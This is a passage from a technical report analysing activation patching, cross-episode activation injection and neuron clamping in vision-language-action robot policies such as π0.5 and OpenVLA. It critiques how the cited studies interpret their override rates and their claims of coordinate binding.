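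*STAGE* also tested an intervention on the actions themselves. A filter called VISA-Rerank generated several candidate actions and chose one that pointed toward the requested target. On individual predictions, all the actions it let through were aligned with the target, compared with 68.2% of OpenVLA's own. The perfect score overstates the one-step improvement, because the filter selects actions with the same test that produces the score. Even so, the improvement was much smaller over 100-step rollouts, where the share in which the arm approached the wrong object fell from 72% to 60%.

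### Paired runs stop sharing observations

After the first altered action, the patched and unpatched runs see different pictures. Any later difference between their actions then mixes the patch's direct effect with the policy's reaction to the altered scene. Writing $o_t^p$ and $o_t^u$ for the observations in the patched and unpatched runs,

$$a_t^p - a_t^u = \underbrace{\psi(h^d, o_t^p, \ell) - \pi(o_t^p, \ell)}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\pi(o_t^p, \ell) - \pi(o_t^u, \ell)}_{\text{reaction to the altered scene}}.$$

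The total can be misleading when the patch is a constant push of 1. The patch adds 1 to the movement at every step, but the policy's corrections back toward 10 increasingly cancel it. The patched and unpatched movements therefore differ by 1 at the first step, then by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Someone who compared only the movements might conclude that the patch had stopped working. By the end, both hands are motionless, but one is at 12 and the other at 10.

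Separating the two terms requires one more forward pass at each step of the patched run, on the same observation but without the patch. The robot doesn't execute the action predicted by this extra pass. Subtracting that action from the patched one gives the patch's direct effect at that step, even late in an episode.

The override rate doesn't make this separation, because it compares the patched actions with actions from the donor's and recipient's own episodes, where the arm may have been in a different position. That is reasonable for an episode-level score, but a high rate late in an episode might partly reflect where earlier injections moved the arm.

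Researchers can also stop patching partway through an episode and let the unmodified policy continue. If it finishes the task, the earlier changes were recoverable. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) runs a similar test with disturbed camera images. It removes the disturbance at a chosen moment and tests whether the policy can recover from the state it has reached.

### Donor and recipient in different phases of a task

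A recorded donor episode may not match the recipient's timing. If the donor closes its gripper at step 40 and the recipient reaches its object only at step 55, matching the runs by step number patches in the donor's gripper-closing activations while the recipient's hand is still moving toward the object. Recomputed activations largely avoid this problem because they come from the recipient's current observation.

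*Not All Features Are Created Equal* tested how much the timing of recorded activations matters in π0.5. The researchers matched donor and recipient by step number, by dynamic time warping of the hands' paths, or by gripper phase, and also tried shuffling the donor's steps. They ran 54 episodes of LIBERO-Goal in each setting.

| How the researchers matched the donor's steps | Override rate |
|---|---|
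| By step number | 100% |
| By dynamic time warping | 94.4% |
| Shuffled | 87.0% |
| By gripper phase | 83.3% |

Time warping left the step order unchanged for five of the nine task pairs, so the 94.4% is weak evidence that the override survives phase alignment, although the paper's main text cites it for this claim. In three other fine-tuned versions of π0.5, warping changed about 70% of the injected steps. The override rate in those versions was 98.1% to 100% when steps were matched by number. It fell to 66.7% to 68.5% with warping, which was no better than the 70.4% to 72.2% with the steps in random order.

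Phase may still matter even though shuffling does so little damage. The hand on the line suggests one reason the damage is small. The donor's movements of −5, −2.5, −1.25 and so on add up to −10 in any order, so the recipient still ends at −7. Time warping repeats some steps and skips others, which can change the total. Repeating the −5 would take the hand to −12. The override rate also favours the original order, since it compares each injected action with the donor's action at the same step number. Whether the gripper closed on the object would be a better test of phase because, unlike the sum of the movements, it depends on their order.

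The donor's recording can also end before the recipient's episode does. When this happened, the researchers stopped injecting and let the policy continue unmodified. This affected fewer than 5% of the simulated episodes that used a donor from another task, and excluding the affected episodes changed π0.5's override rate on LIBERO-Goal by at most one point. On the physical arm, the policy cycled through fragments of its trained tasks after the recording ended, so scoring those rollouts at a late fixed time would partly measure the unpatched policy.

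### Longer action chunks delay correction

A policy that predicts action chunks can't react to an error until its next forward pass. Suppose the policy on the line plans four movements at once (5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625) and a patch adds 2 to the first. The hand stays 2 off its unpatched path for all four steps, and only the next chunk begins to correct it. With one movement per pass, the deviation would have fallen to 0.25 by step 4.

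Since a patch acts on a forward pass, it can also change every action in the chunk. If it adds 2 to all four movements, the hand is 8 units off before the policy sees a new picture. A "single-step" patch can therefore influence up to 50 actions in π0.5, compared with one action in OpenVLA.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, OpenVLA-OFT predicts 8 actions per chunk, GR00T N1.5 predicts 16, SmolVLA and π0.5 predict 50, and ACT, a control policy without language input, predicts 100. Episodes last at most 300 steps, so if a robot executes every action in a chunk before predicting again, patching "at every step" means at most 38 patches per episode in OpenVLA-OFT and six in π0.5. A difference in the effect of patching between two policies might then reflect how often each one receives new observations, as well as how it represents the task.

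The researchers expect, but haven't tested, that policies which rely more on the current observation between chunks will be less tied to recorded locations. One way to test this would be to keep the same policy and patch but execute 10, 25 or all 50 actions before each new prediction, which would vary the delay without changing the network.

### Compounding error in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains policies to copy demonstrations, have long studied how small mistakes affect whole episodes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) presents a bound that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. If a policy has a probability $\epsilon$ of choosing a different action from a deterministic expert at each state, and an episode has $H$ steps, its expected loss compared with the expert is at most of the order of

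$$\min\{H,\; \epsilon H^2\}.$$

The loss grows quadratically with episode length when the policy can't recover from a mistake. If each step has probability $\epsilon$ of a mistake, the first one happens at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and the policy loses the remaining $H - t + 1$ steps of an $H$-step episode. With $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, the expected loss is 4.9 steps in an episode of 100 and 18.8 in an episode of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If the policy recovered immediately after each mistake, the expected losses would be only 0.1 and 0.2 steps. The paper also shows that in the worst case no learning algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can query the expert for more demonstrations during learning.

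A patch acts like a mistake that the researcher introduces on purpose. The bound explains why a small one-step effect can cause a failed episode, but it describes the worst case, and the hand on the line recovers from any single push. The outcome depends on whether the policy learned to correct errors like the one the patch creates. A demonstrator who always reaches straight for the apple gives the policy few examples of how to reach it from 10 cm to the right.

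Policies trained on demonstrations receive new images and can respond to them, but they may respond badly in situations that the demonstrations never covered. A patch that moves the arm into such a situation can cause a failure without removing anything necessary for the task. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* attributes the fragility of some steered policies partly to a lack of closed-loop correction in policies trained on demonstrations, which is too strong as a general description of these policies.

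### Treatments that vary over time

Patching at every step has a close parallel in medical statistics. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives the example of HIV care before 2016, when doctors started antiretroviral therapy only once a patient's count of CD4 immune cells had fallen below a threshold. Therapy then raised the count, so the count and the treatment influenced each other, and both influenced the patient's health. For a robot, the patch corresponds to the treatment, the observation to the CD4 count, and task success to the health outcome.

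*Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* defines a static treatment regime as one that ignores how the patient responds, and a dynamic regime as one that adjusts to the patient's condition. A recorded donor is like a static regime because the researcher fixes all its activations before the recipient moves. A recomputed donor is like a dynamic regime. Patches that match at the first step may still have different effects, just as static and dynamic regimes can when the first dose is the same.

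Medical researchers also warn against holding too much fixed. If therapy improves health partly by raising the CD4 count, an analysis that compares only patients with equal counts misses that part of the benefit. *Enhancing causal inference in population-based neuroimaging data in children and adolescents* describes the same problem with ordinary regression, which holds fixed later variables that the earlier exposure has changed. The one-step effect is measured with such variables held fixed by design, so it leaves out everything a patch does by moving the arm and can't stand in for an episode effect.

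The epidemiologist James Robins developed methods for estimating such effects from records of patients who were not randomly assigned to treatments. One of them, the g-formula, can give correct estimates even when treatment and the patient's condition influence each other, as *gfoRmula* explains. Researchers with a simulator rarely need it because they can run the episode from the same starting state with and without the patch.

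Feedback also makes it hard to separate cause from effect when researchers analyse rollouts without controlling the intervention. A feature that is highly active in failed episodes may have caused the failures, or it may be responding to an empty gripper after the arm has missed the object. Similarly, if a steering system intervenes only when the arm hesitates, steps with steering would look worse than steps without it, even if the steering helped. For a fair comparison, each time the arm hesitated, the system would choose at random whether to intervene.

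### What to state with a patching result

None of these studies proposes a reporting standard for patches in a closed loop. The recommendations below are this report's own, based on the example and evidence above.

- When the patch acts and for how long. This includes the step numbers, the number of forward passes, how many actions the robot executes after each pass, and what happens if the donor's recording runs out.
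- How the donor and recipient match. The donor's activations may come from the same step number, from the same phase of the task or from the recipient's current observation. It also matters whether the arms started in the same position.
- Which random seeds the runs share. This applies to the object layout and any randomness in the simulator, as well as to the noise in each forward pass of a flow-matching policy.
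- The one-step effect and the episode effect, ideally for the same patch. For a patch that acts repeatedly, the one-step effect should come from several moments in the episode.

The choice of seeds can change the success rate more than many patches do. On one LIBERO-10 task, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* found that π0.5 succeeded in 0 of 25 episodes with one range of consecutive seeds, but in 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 with the neighbouring ranges. The researchers attribute this to particular object layouts. If the patched runs had used the first range and the unpatched runs a neighbouring one, a patch with no effect would have appeared to make the policy fail every time.

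A researcher who has measured both effects can also tell apart failures that look alike. If the one-step effect is large but the episode effect is close to zero, the policy probably corrected the error. If the one-step effect is small and the episode fails, the patch may have acted for many steps, come just before a grasp, or pushed the arm into a situation the policy couldn't recover from. Stopping the patch at different times would help separate these cases, since a policy that can recover should then finish the task.

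## Replaying the activations of one episode in another

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* intervenes on six policies in more than 420,000 rollouts. In its best-known result, inserting activations recorded during one task into π0.5 while it views the scene of another makes it carry out the first task's movements. The researchers conclude that fine-tuned policies run motor programs tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace.

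The evidence is strong for the redirection but much weaker for the conclusion about coordinates. The patch to π0.5 was so close to the output that the arm would have gone to the recorded place regardless of how the policy computed its destination.

### The procedure and its three variants

Activation injection works in four steps:

1. Let the policy complete the donor task, and save the activations of the chosen layers at every forward pass.
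2. Start an episode of the recipient task in its own scene.
3. At each forward pass, overwrite the same layers with the activations saved at the same point of the donor episode.
4. Let the rest of the network run, execute the resulting actions, and repeat with the next image.

For π0.5, the main experiments overwrite all 50 action positions at layers 16 and 17 of the action expert.

The experiments pair donor and recipient episodes in three ways. In empty-prompt injection, the donor has the correct instruction and the recipient has none. In same-scene injection, both episodes take place in the same scene. In cross-task injection, the donor comes from a different task.

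The empty-prompt version tests whether activations can replace a missing instruction. Without an instruction, π0.5 completes 5.8% of LIBERO-Goal episodes, 31.6% of LIBERO-Object and 55.0% of LIBERO-Spatial, compared with 91% to 93% with one. Writing the donor's activations into the backbone recovers 88% of the lost success on Goal, 69% on Object and 62% on Spatial. The gain on Spatial could be due to chance, since each condition had only 50 episodes (p = 0.13). In OpenVLA-OFT, the same kind of injection recovers only 14% to 15%.

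These figures come from the November 2026 version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. The earlier workshop version covered three policies and about 25,000 rollouts. An older project page describes the behaviour after empty-prompt injection as near-identical to normal and presents this as evidence that vision dominates. The newer recovery rates are lower than that description suggests. The inference is also doubtful for π0.5, because its image tokens can attend to the instruction. Activations recorded with the correct instruction may therefore contain information about it, even at the image positions.

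Same-scene injection roughly indicates how much the procedure itself harms performance. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeds in 71.8% to 87.8% of these episodes, depending on the suite, so overwriting its activations doesn't necessarily disable it.

### Cross-task injection in six policies

The table gives the override rate (how often the injected policy's action resembles the donor's more than the recipient's) and how often the robot still completed the recipient task.

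| Policy | Episodes | Override rate | Recipient task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| ACT | 10 | 0.0% | 70.0% |

The rates in the table depend on the measure and the benchmark, so they don't reliably rank how easily each policy can be redirected. GR00T's 57.0% drops to 6.7% when measured by hand velocity with ties included. The 57.0% also varies by suite, from 85.6% on LIBERO-Goal to 33.3% on LIBERO-Long. X-VLA's rate was 99.8% on LIBERO but 54.2% on a simulated WidowX arm.

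SmolVLA's rate might be lower because the intervention on it was weaker. In the other policies, the researchers overwrote a layer's full output, which is the whole residual stream. SmolVLA's code runs the parts of each layer separately, so they overwrote only what the feed-forward network adds to the stream. The rest of the stream still came from the recipient's own scene.

Injection left ACT's actions bit-for-bit identical, so the overwritten site evidently had no influence on the output. The zero for ACT therefore isn't evidence of resistance either.

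The loss of success on the recipient task also needs a control, because changing the instruction alone can cause it. When the researchers gave π0.5 another task's instruction on LIBERO-Goal and injected nothing, success on the scene's original task fell from 91.5% to zero. On that suite, failure at the recipient task is weak evidence that injection had an effect unless the recipient keeps its own instruction, as it did in the dose tests and the physical trials described below.

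### Backbone and expert

In SmolVLA, injecting the expert's activations overrode the recipient task in 78.6% of episodes, compared with 25.6% for the backbone's. In failed episodes, the arm reached for the wrong place after expert injection but tended to stall until time ran out after backbone injection. The researchers infer that the backbone selects the goal and the expert generates the movement.

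That division of labour is plausible, but the comparison alone doesn't establish it. The expert is closer to the output, so an edit there has fewer chances to be diluted or corrected. Stalling could also result simply from a mismatch between backbone activations recorded in one scene and an expert acting in another.

Backbone activations can redirect an arm in other setups. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) replaced everything that π0.5's expert reads from the backbone with values computed from another task's opening image and instruction, and did so at every forward pass. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of 200 controls. For GR00T N1.7 the count was 121 of 200. Neither policy ever completed the other task, which is unsurprising because the inserted values always came from the start of the task,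 before the gripper should close.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* includes a better test of the backbone's role, which removes the goal and then tries to restore it. The researchers replaced the instruction with function words that took up the same number of tokens, so that every other token kept its position. They then edited one backbone layer to see whether the policy would complete a chosen task in a scene that allowed several. The simplest edit, a patch, replaces the activations at the instruction's positions with their average under the true instruction. A second edit adds, at each position, the average difference between the activations under the true instruction and those under the filler. A third averages that difference over positions and adds the same direction at every position.

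| Successful episodes | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Filler, no edit | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler, patch | 137/150 | 44/50 | – | – | – |
| Filler, difference by position | – | 26/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| Filler, one direction | 113/150 | 0/150 | – | – | – |
| Filler, random direction | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |
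| Filler, another task's edit | 2/150 | 1/150 | 0/90 | 0/100 | 0/30 |

The patch restores π0.5 almost completely. Adding a single direction at layer 2 of its backbone works in 113 of 150 episodes, whereas edits at layers 9 and 13 failed in a pilot. This fits the single-step results from *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, in which the noun mattered most in early layers. X-VLA's encoder spreads the instruction into the image tokens, so the edit had to cover those tokens as well. OpenVLA-OFT hardly responded to any edit.

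These edits leave the policy's vision working, unlike cross-task injection into the last layers. The rest of the backbone and the whole expert still compute from the current image, and the robot completes a full task. This is good evidence that the goal enters through the backbone in four of the five policies. It is less informative about competing instructions, because the filler contains no request. The researchers also computed each edit from successful episodes in the same scene, so the edits restore goals the policy could already carry out there.

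### Trials on a physical arm

The researchers repeated cross-task injection on a UR10e industrial arm from Universal Robots. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and the fine-tuned model succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary trials. The injection experiments used two of these tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. The instruction was always for the recipient task, and the activations came from the other task.

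| | Arm performs the block task when told to move the toy | Arm performs the toy task when told to stack the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's activations | 26/26 | 18/26 |
| No injection | 0/24 | 0/25 |
| Random direction of the same length | 0/25 | 1/23 |

In the eight failures in the second column, the arm reached for the toy, the gripper failed to hold it, and the arm then did something else. An exact replay would have continued to the bowl with an empty gripper, so the arm may have changed course after the recording ran out, when the unmodified policy took over again.

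In another 50 trials, the researchers moved the donor task's object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. The arm went to the recorded position every time. If nothing was there, the gripper closed on air. If the researchers had swapped the two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. But when they removed the injection and gave the policy the donor task's instruction, the arm reached for the object in its new position.

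### What an edit at the last layers can show

The paper concludes that the injected program is tied to absolute workspace coordinates and does not depend on the visible scene. The most direct evidence for this is the 50 trials with moved objects. Their value as evidence depends on how far the injected layers are from the output.

The expert has 18 layers, and the appendix that compares them numbers them from 0 to 17, so layers 16 and 17 are the last two. Once the donor's values replace the output of layer 17 at all 50 action positions, nothing from the recipient's image can reach the action. The edit at layer 16 makes no difference, because it can affect the action only through the output of layer 17, which the edit at layer 17 overwrites.

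The paper's noise check confirms this, since the injected policy reproduced the donor's action exactly, but the paper discusses the result only as a problem of noise. The researchers also reused the donor's noise on the physical arm.

The physical experiment is then equivalent to saving the donor's motor commands in a file and sending them to the arm again. Suppose a policy can find an apple by sight wherever it lies. If someone records the last layers while the policy reaches for an apple on the left, then moves the apple to the right and replays the recording, the arm goes left, because the recording contains the finished movement, computed after the policy had found the apple on the left. A policy that had memorised the apple's position would produce the same 50 out of 50, so the test can't distinguish the two policies.

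This objection is original to this report. Chen and colleagues make a similar point when they acknowledge that their injection removes the policy's access to a live representation, but they are discussing their own experiment and don't apply the point to the claim about coordinates.

In the physical trials, the policy reached for the moved object when no activations were injected. The researchers take this to mean that the locking to coordinates comes from the injected program. That seems right, but it undercuts the broader claim, because if only the replay fails to follow the object, the locking is a property of the recorded activations.

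The paper also acknowledges that the program might be bound to coordinates relative to the scene, which the researchers have not tested by shifting the whole simulated world. In LIBERO, the program might also be a series of changes in position, which would lead to the recorded place only if the robot started where it did in the donor episode.

Most of the simulated evidence is also limited because it shows that injection changes the task but not whether the arm is heading for an object or a location. The paper's comparison with random directions cites 1,614 episodes of π0.5 injection on LIBERO-Goal, so that suite probably supplied most of the 1,968 episodes in the table. Its tasks share one scene. If the donor task involves a wine bottle, the bottle stands in essentially the same place in the recipient's episode, so an arm that goes to the recorded coordinates also goes to the bottle.

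### Partial doses, shuffled steps and smaller training sets

Other experiments in the paper could in principle answer the objection. The most promising is a test in which the researchers mixed the donor's activations with the live ones. At layers 16 and 17 they wrote in

$$(1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{live}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{donor}},$$

so that the recipient's scene could still influence the action at every dose below 1. They used seven pairs of LIBERO-Goal tasks with five episodes each.

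| $\alpha$ | Episodes that resemble the donor | Recipient task completed | Mean cosine with donor | Mean cosine with recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0/35 | 34/35 | 0.360 | 0.904 |
| 0.25 | 4/35 | 19/35 | 0.475 | 0.782 |
| 0.5 | 34/35 | 3/35 | 0.705 | 0.312 |
| 0.75 | 35/35 | 5/35 | 0.604 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 35/35 | 4/35 | 0.551 | 0.147 |

At a dose of 0.5, 34 of 35 episodes follow the donor, even though half of the signal seems to be live. But the researchers mixed at two layers in a row. If the mixture at layer 17 acts on an output already computed from the mixture at layer 16, then the live content of layer 16 reaches the output with a weight of only

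$$(1-\alpha)^2.$$

The live signal's share is 56% at a dose of 0.25, 25% at 0.5 and 6% at 0.75. This puts the switch from live to donor at a dose of about 0.3, within the observed range of 0.25 to 0.5. The calculation is rough because it leaves out what layer 17 adds. Ordinary averaging of the two signals could therefore explain much of the pattern in the table. The researchers also interpret the effect as a graded bias rather than a program that switches on all at once.

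Surprisingly, the actions have a higher cosine similarity to the donor's at a dose of 0.5 than at full dose. The unmatched noise in the simulated runs is a likely explanation, because the live part of the computation can remove some of that noise at half dose.

These experiments don't test whether the policy ties its movement to fixed coordinates, because the tasks again share one layout. A better test would move the object and then reduce the share of replayed activations. If the policy does tie its movement to coordinates, the arm should keep going to the object's old location even when much of the signal from the current episode remains.

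The phase-alignment tests don't help with this question either, since replayed movements add up to the same total in any order.

The researchers also tested whether a small training set causes the binding. They fine-tuned π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal with 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations and repeated the injection. With each training set, the injection overrode the recipient task in 54 of 54 episodes, compared with 1 of 54 without injection. They conclude that the number of demonstrations makes no difference. But if injection at the last layers is a replay, this result was almost certain, because one can replay the output of any competent policy regardless of how much data it was trained on.

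The same point affects the paper's prediction that more diverse training data should make policies harder to override. An edit that sets the output should work equally well on a policy that generalises very well. Chen and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes. On a physical arm, this raised success with objects in unseen positions from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. Replaying last-layer activations in that policy with the object moved would be a useful control. If the arm still went to the recorded place every time, the test could not detect whether a policy is bound to coordinates.

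The researchers also support the claim with a test that doesn't use injection. They changed the object's name in the instruction, kept the scene fixed and found no significant difference in the hand's final position. In LIBERO-Object, the test covered 220 episodes (p = 0.25). They infer that π0.5 needs an object name to start the task but doesn't use it to determine where the arm moves. But the final position is a poor measure in that suite because every task ends at the same basket, whichever object the arm picked up. The point where the gripper first closes would be more informative.

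### Are the injected activations too unnatural?

A more common objection to patching is that the inserted values are unlike any the network normally computes in that situation. The altered behaviour might then be a malfunction, with the policy falling back on a familiar movement.

The researchers measured how unusual the activations were with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives the distance of a vector $h$ from the mean $\mu$ of a reference set, scaled by how much that set varies in each direction:

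$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the reference set. The researchers built that set from six LIBERO-Goal tasks and took the injected activations from the other four. They then repeated the measurement with those four donor tasks included in the reference set.

| | Natural, mean distance | Injected, mean distance | Injected activations within the 95th percentile of natural ones |
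|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, donor tasks excluded | 18.0 | 46.9 | 0.4% |
| Layer 17, donor tasks excluded | 16.7 | 34.4 | 6.5% |
| Layer 16, donor tasks included | 20.0 | 32.9 | 9.1% |
| Layer 17, donor tasks included | 17.9 | 24.8 | 38.9% |

Part of the gap therefore arises because the first reference set contains no examples of the donor tasks. Some of the gap remains when those examples are included, so the injected activations are unusual compared with either reference set.

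The random-vector control tests whether unusual activations are enough to cause the override, since the random vectors were at least as far from the natural activations as the replayed ones were. Over 200 episodes, the override rate was 45.5% (48.0% on LIBERO-Goal and 43.0% on LIBERO-Object), close to the 50% expected by chance. With random vectors, the physical arm moved incoherently and performed the donor task in 1 of 48 trials.

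This control shows quite convincingly that the content of the donor's activations matters. Disturbing the policy's last layers by the same amount is not enough to make it switch to the donor's task.

A random direction differs from the donor episode's activations in more than content. The researchers drew a new direction at each forward pass, so the disturbances would tend to cancel over an episode, whereas the donor's activations follow a coherent sequence. Random vectors also lack the structure that all real activations share. Activations from a third task would be a closer control, because they are real and ordered but belong to neither task being compared. If they sent the arm to the third task's object, that would confirm that the activations' specific content determines where the arm goes.

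The control can't answer the question about coordinates either, because replaying a finished movement would also outperform random noise. Unnatural activations are a minor concern at the very end of the network, since no later layer processes them. Patching an earlier layer is more informative because the policy can still respond to the scene, but unnatural activations there can disrupt every layer that follows.

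### Where policies reach without injection

The claim about coordinates can also be tested by moving an object without intervening on the network. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that π0.5's success rates fall from 92–98% to 8–38% when objects change position in LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of the LIBERO tasks. The researchers argue that coordinate binding explains such failures. Some newer studies also recorded where the arm went, which a low success rate doesn't show.

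In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object in five LIBERO-Object tasks, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six policies almost always went to the place where the requested object had been in training. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

To find out why π0.5 succeeds so rarely, they then cut attention links in the intact policy. They counted successes more strictly in this test, which lowered the count before any cuts from 42 reaches to 29. Blocking attention from the image tokens to the instruction reduced the count to zero, while blocking direct attention from the action tokens to the instruction raised it to 64. With the objects in their original places, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded after the second cut.

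π0.5 thus seems to locate the named object in the image and to use that location, while the instruction's direct route to the action pulls the arm toward the old place. This is a different account from a motor program that ignores the scene. It also conflicts with the inference that the object's name plays no part in choosing the destination. When Zhang and colleagues kept a scene fixed and requested another object, π0.5 usually went to the place where that other object had been in training.

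Chen and colleagues also found a mixture of memory and vision. When they moved the target by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it. When they swapped two objects, the policy often went to the familiar place and picked up whatever was there. In nine trials they both swapped and shifted the objects, and every time the arm followed the wrong object to its shifted position. They describe these failures as "neither fixed-coordinate replay nor a complete loss of visual feedback". The policy seems to rely on memory for the rough location, then use the camera to guide the reach.

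Policies may differ in how much they rely on memory. *Affordance Field Intervention* (2025) reports that π0's success rate fell to 15% when the target moved 10 cm along one axis and to 5% when it moved 15 cm. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that attention from the object's name follows a moved object in π0.5 but not in π0. By contrast, *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) describes an adapted version of π0.5 that adjusted its reach when someone moved a block partway through, though this was a demonstration without a measured success rate.

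A variant of the goal-restoration experiment could directly test coordinate binding. A researcher would move the object, give π0.5 the filler instruction, and restore the goal by patching activations recorded before the move into the early backbone. The later layers would still process the current image. If the arm went to the object's old location, the patch would have carried that location along with the goal. If the arm went to the object, the policy would have located it from the current image.

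## Steering OpenVLA and π0-FAST by fixing neuron activations

Replaying another episode's activations transfers a whole movement. Steering usually has a narrower aim, such as making the arm move more slowly while it continues its task. Häon and colleagues tried to do this by finding a few neurons that seemed to represent "slow", "low" or "up" and holding them at a constant value while the model controlled the robot. They tested the method on OpenVLA in simulation and on a real arm running π0-FAST, a 3-billion-parameter relative of π0 that outputs actions as tokens instead of using flow matching.

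The experiments give reasonable evidence that "low" and "slow" neurons can change a movement, but weaker evidence for "high" and "fast" neurons. The paper reports no success rates, and a later test by another group suggests that strong steering of this kind often makes the robot fail.

### Reading a neuron as a list of words

Every transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token position separately. Each neuron in this network has an activation $m_i(x)$, which depends on the input $x$, and a fixed value vector $w_i$. The network's output is a weighted sum of the value vectors:

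$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, w_i.$$

A neuron's value vector is what the neuron adds to the residual stream per unit of activation. It has the same number of dimensions as the vectors the model converts into token scores at its last step, so researchers can apply that step to a value vector and list the tokens whose scores it raises most. For one neuron in π0, the list includes "tough", "strength" and "toughness". For another, it consists of given names such as Javier and Jorge.

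Häon and colleagues examined ten random neurons per layer in π0 and in PaliGemma, the model it started from. They counted a neuron as having a pattern if at least four of its top 30 tokens had something in common. The share of neurons with a pattern was similar in both models, even though π0 outputs only actions. Action tokens appeared among the top tokens at every layer, most often at the last one.

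However, these lists describe weights, which may still be readable simply because changing them would have done little to reduce the loss in robot training. The labels may also be unreliable, because a neuron in an early layer writes to a stream that many later layers change before the model scores any tokens. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) found that in language models, steering vectors worked better in early and middle layers, where their word lists were diffuse, than in late layers, where their word associations were clearer.

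The method also requires a policy with a vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* warns that language-model tools can still produce plausible numbers on policies that lack the features those tools depend on, such as a single matrix that converts vectors into token scores. OpenVLA and π0-FAST have such a matrix, but π0.5's action expert outputs continuous movements, so its neurons can't be translated directly into words.

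### Holding the chosen neurons at a constant

The next step is to group neurons by meaning. Häon and colleagues chose some groups by hand. For others, they averaged the embeddings of each neuron's top five tokens, weighted by score, and clustered neurons with similar averages. They then took the cluster closest to a word such as "up". *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) applies this kind of steering to models that navigate from instructions, but uses a simpler rule that selects every neuron with a relevant word among its top tokens.

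If $S$ is the chosen group, steering replaces each of its activations with a constant $\alpha$:

$$\tilde m_i(x) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } i \in S,\\ m_i(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is often called clamping. The change in the layer's output is

$$\Delta = \sum_{i \in S} \bigl(\alpha - m_i(x)\bigr)\, w_i.$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with value vectors $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.2, 1)$. A neuron's score for a word is the dot product of its value vector with the word's vector, which is $(3, 0)$ for "fast" and $(0, 3)$ for "apple". The first neuron scores 3 for "fast" and 0 for "apple", so we label it a "fast" neuron. The second scores 0.6 for "fast" and 3 for "apple".

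For some camera image, the two activations are 0.5 and 2, so the layer outputs

$$0.5\,(1,0) + 2\,(0.2,1) = (0.9,\ 2).$$

Clamping the first neuron at 10 changes the output to $(10.4, 2)$, a shift of $(9.5, 0)$. If the neuron's natural activation is 4 for the next image, the same clamp shifts the output by only $(6, 0)$. The size of the shift therefore depends on the neuron's natural activation, even though the clamped value is constant. Whether the arm speeds up depends on how the later layers use the output's first number, which we can't determine from the word list.

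The formula specifies neurons but not token positions, so the clamp seems to act on image, instruction and action tokens. That makes it broader than a patch to a single noun.

### "Fast" and "slow" neurons in OpenVLA

The main simulation experiment used a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long. Häon and colleagues built "fast" and "slow" clusters of 10 and 20 neurons by hand and clamped their activations at 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 20. They ran each of the ten tasks ten times per setting. The robot's hand moved 27.73% farther on average with the "fast" clusters clamped than with the "slow" ones, and up to 148.54% farther in some settings.

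The interventions on the two clusters clamp the same number of neurons at the same value, so any disturbance that such a clamp would cause regardless of the neurons chosen should affect both. A difference between their effects therefore suggests that the choice of neurons matters.

But the comparison can't show that the "fast" neurons made the robot faster, because the paper doesn't report how far the hand moved without steering in this experiment. Both interventions could have slowed the arm. For example, if the hand moved 10 cm over some period without steering, 9 cm with "fast" and 7 cm with "slow", then "fast" would still produce 29% more movement than "slow".

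A "slow" cluster could also reduce movement by making the policy fail, and displacement alone can't distinguish a stalled arm from a careful one. Häon and colleagues note that a cluster may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) disturbed OpenVLA's activations with imperfect reconstructions and found that failed rollouts typically collapsed to near-zero actions. The camera image then stopped changing, so the policy stayed stalled.

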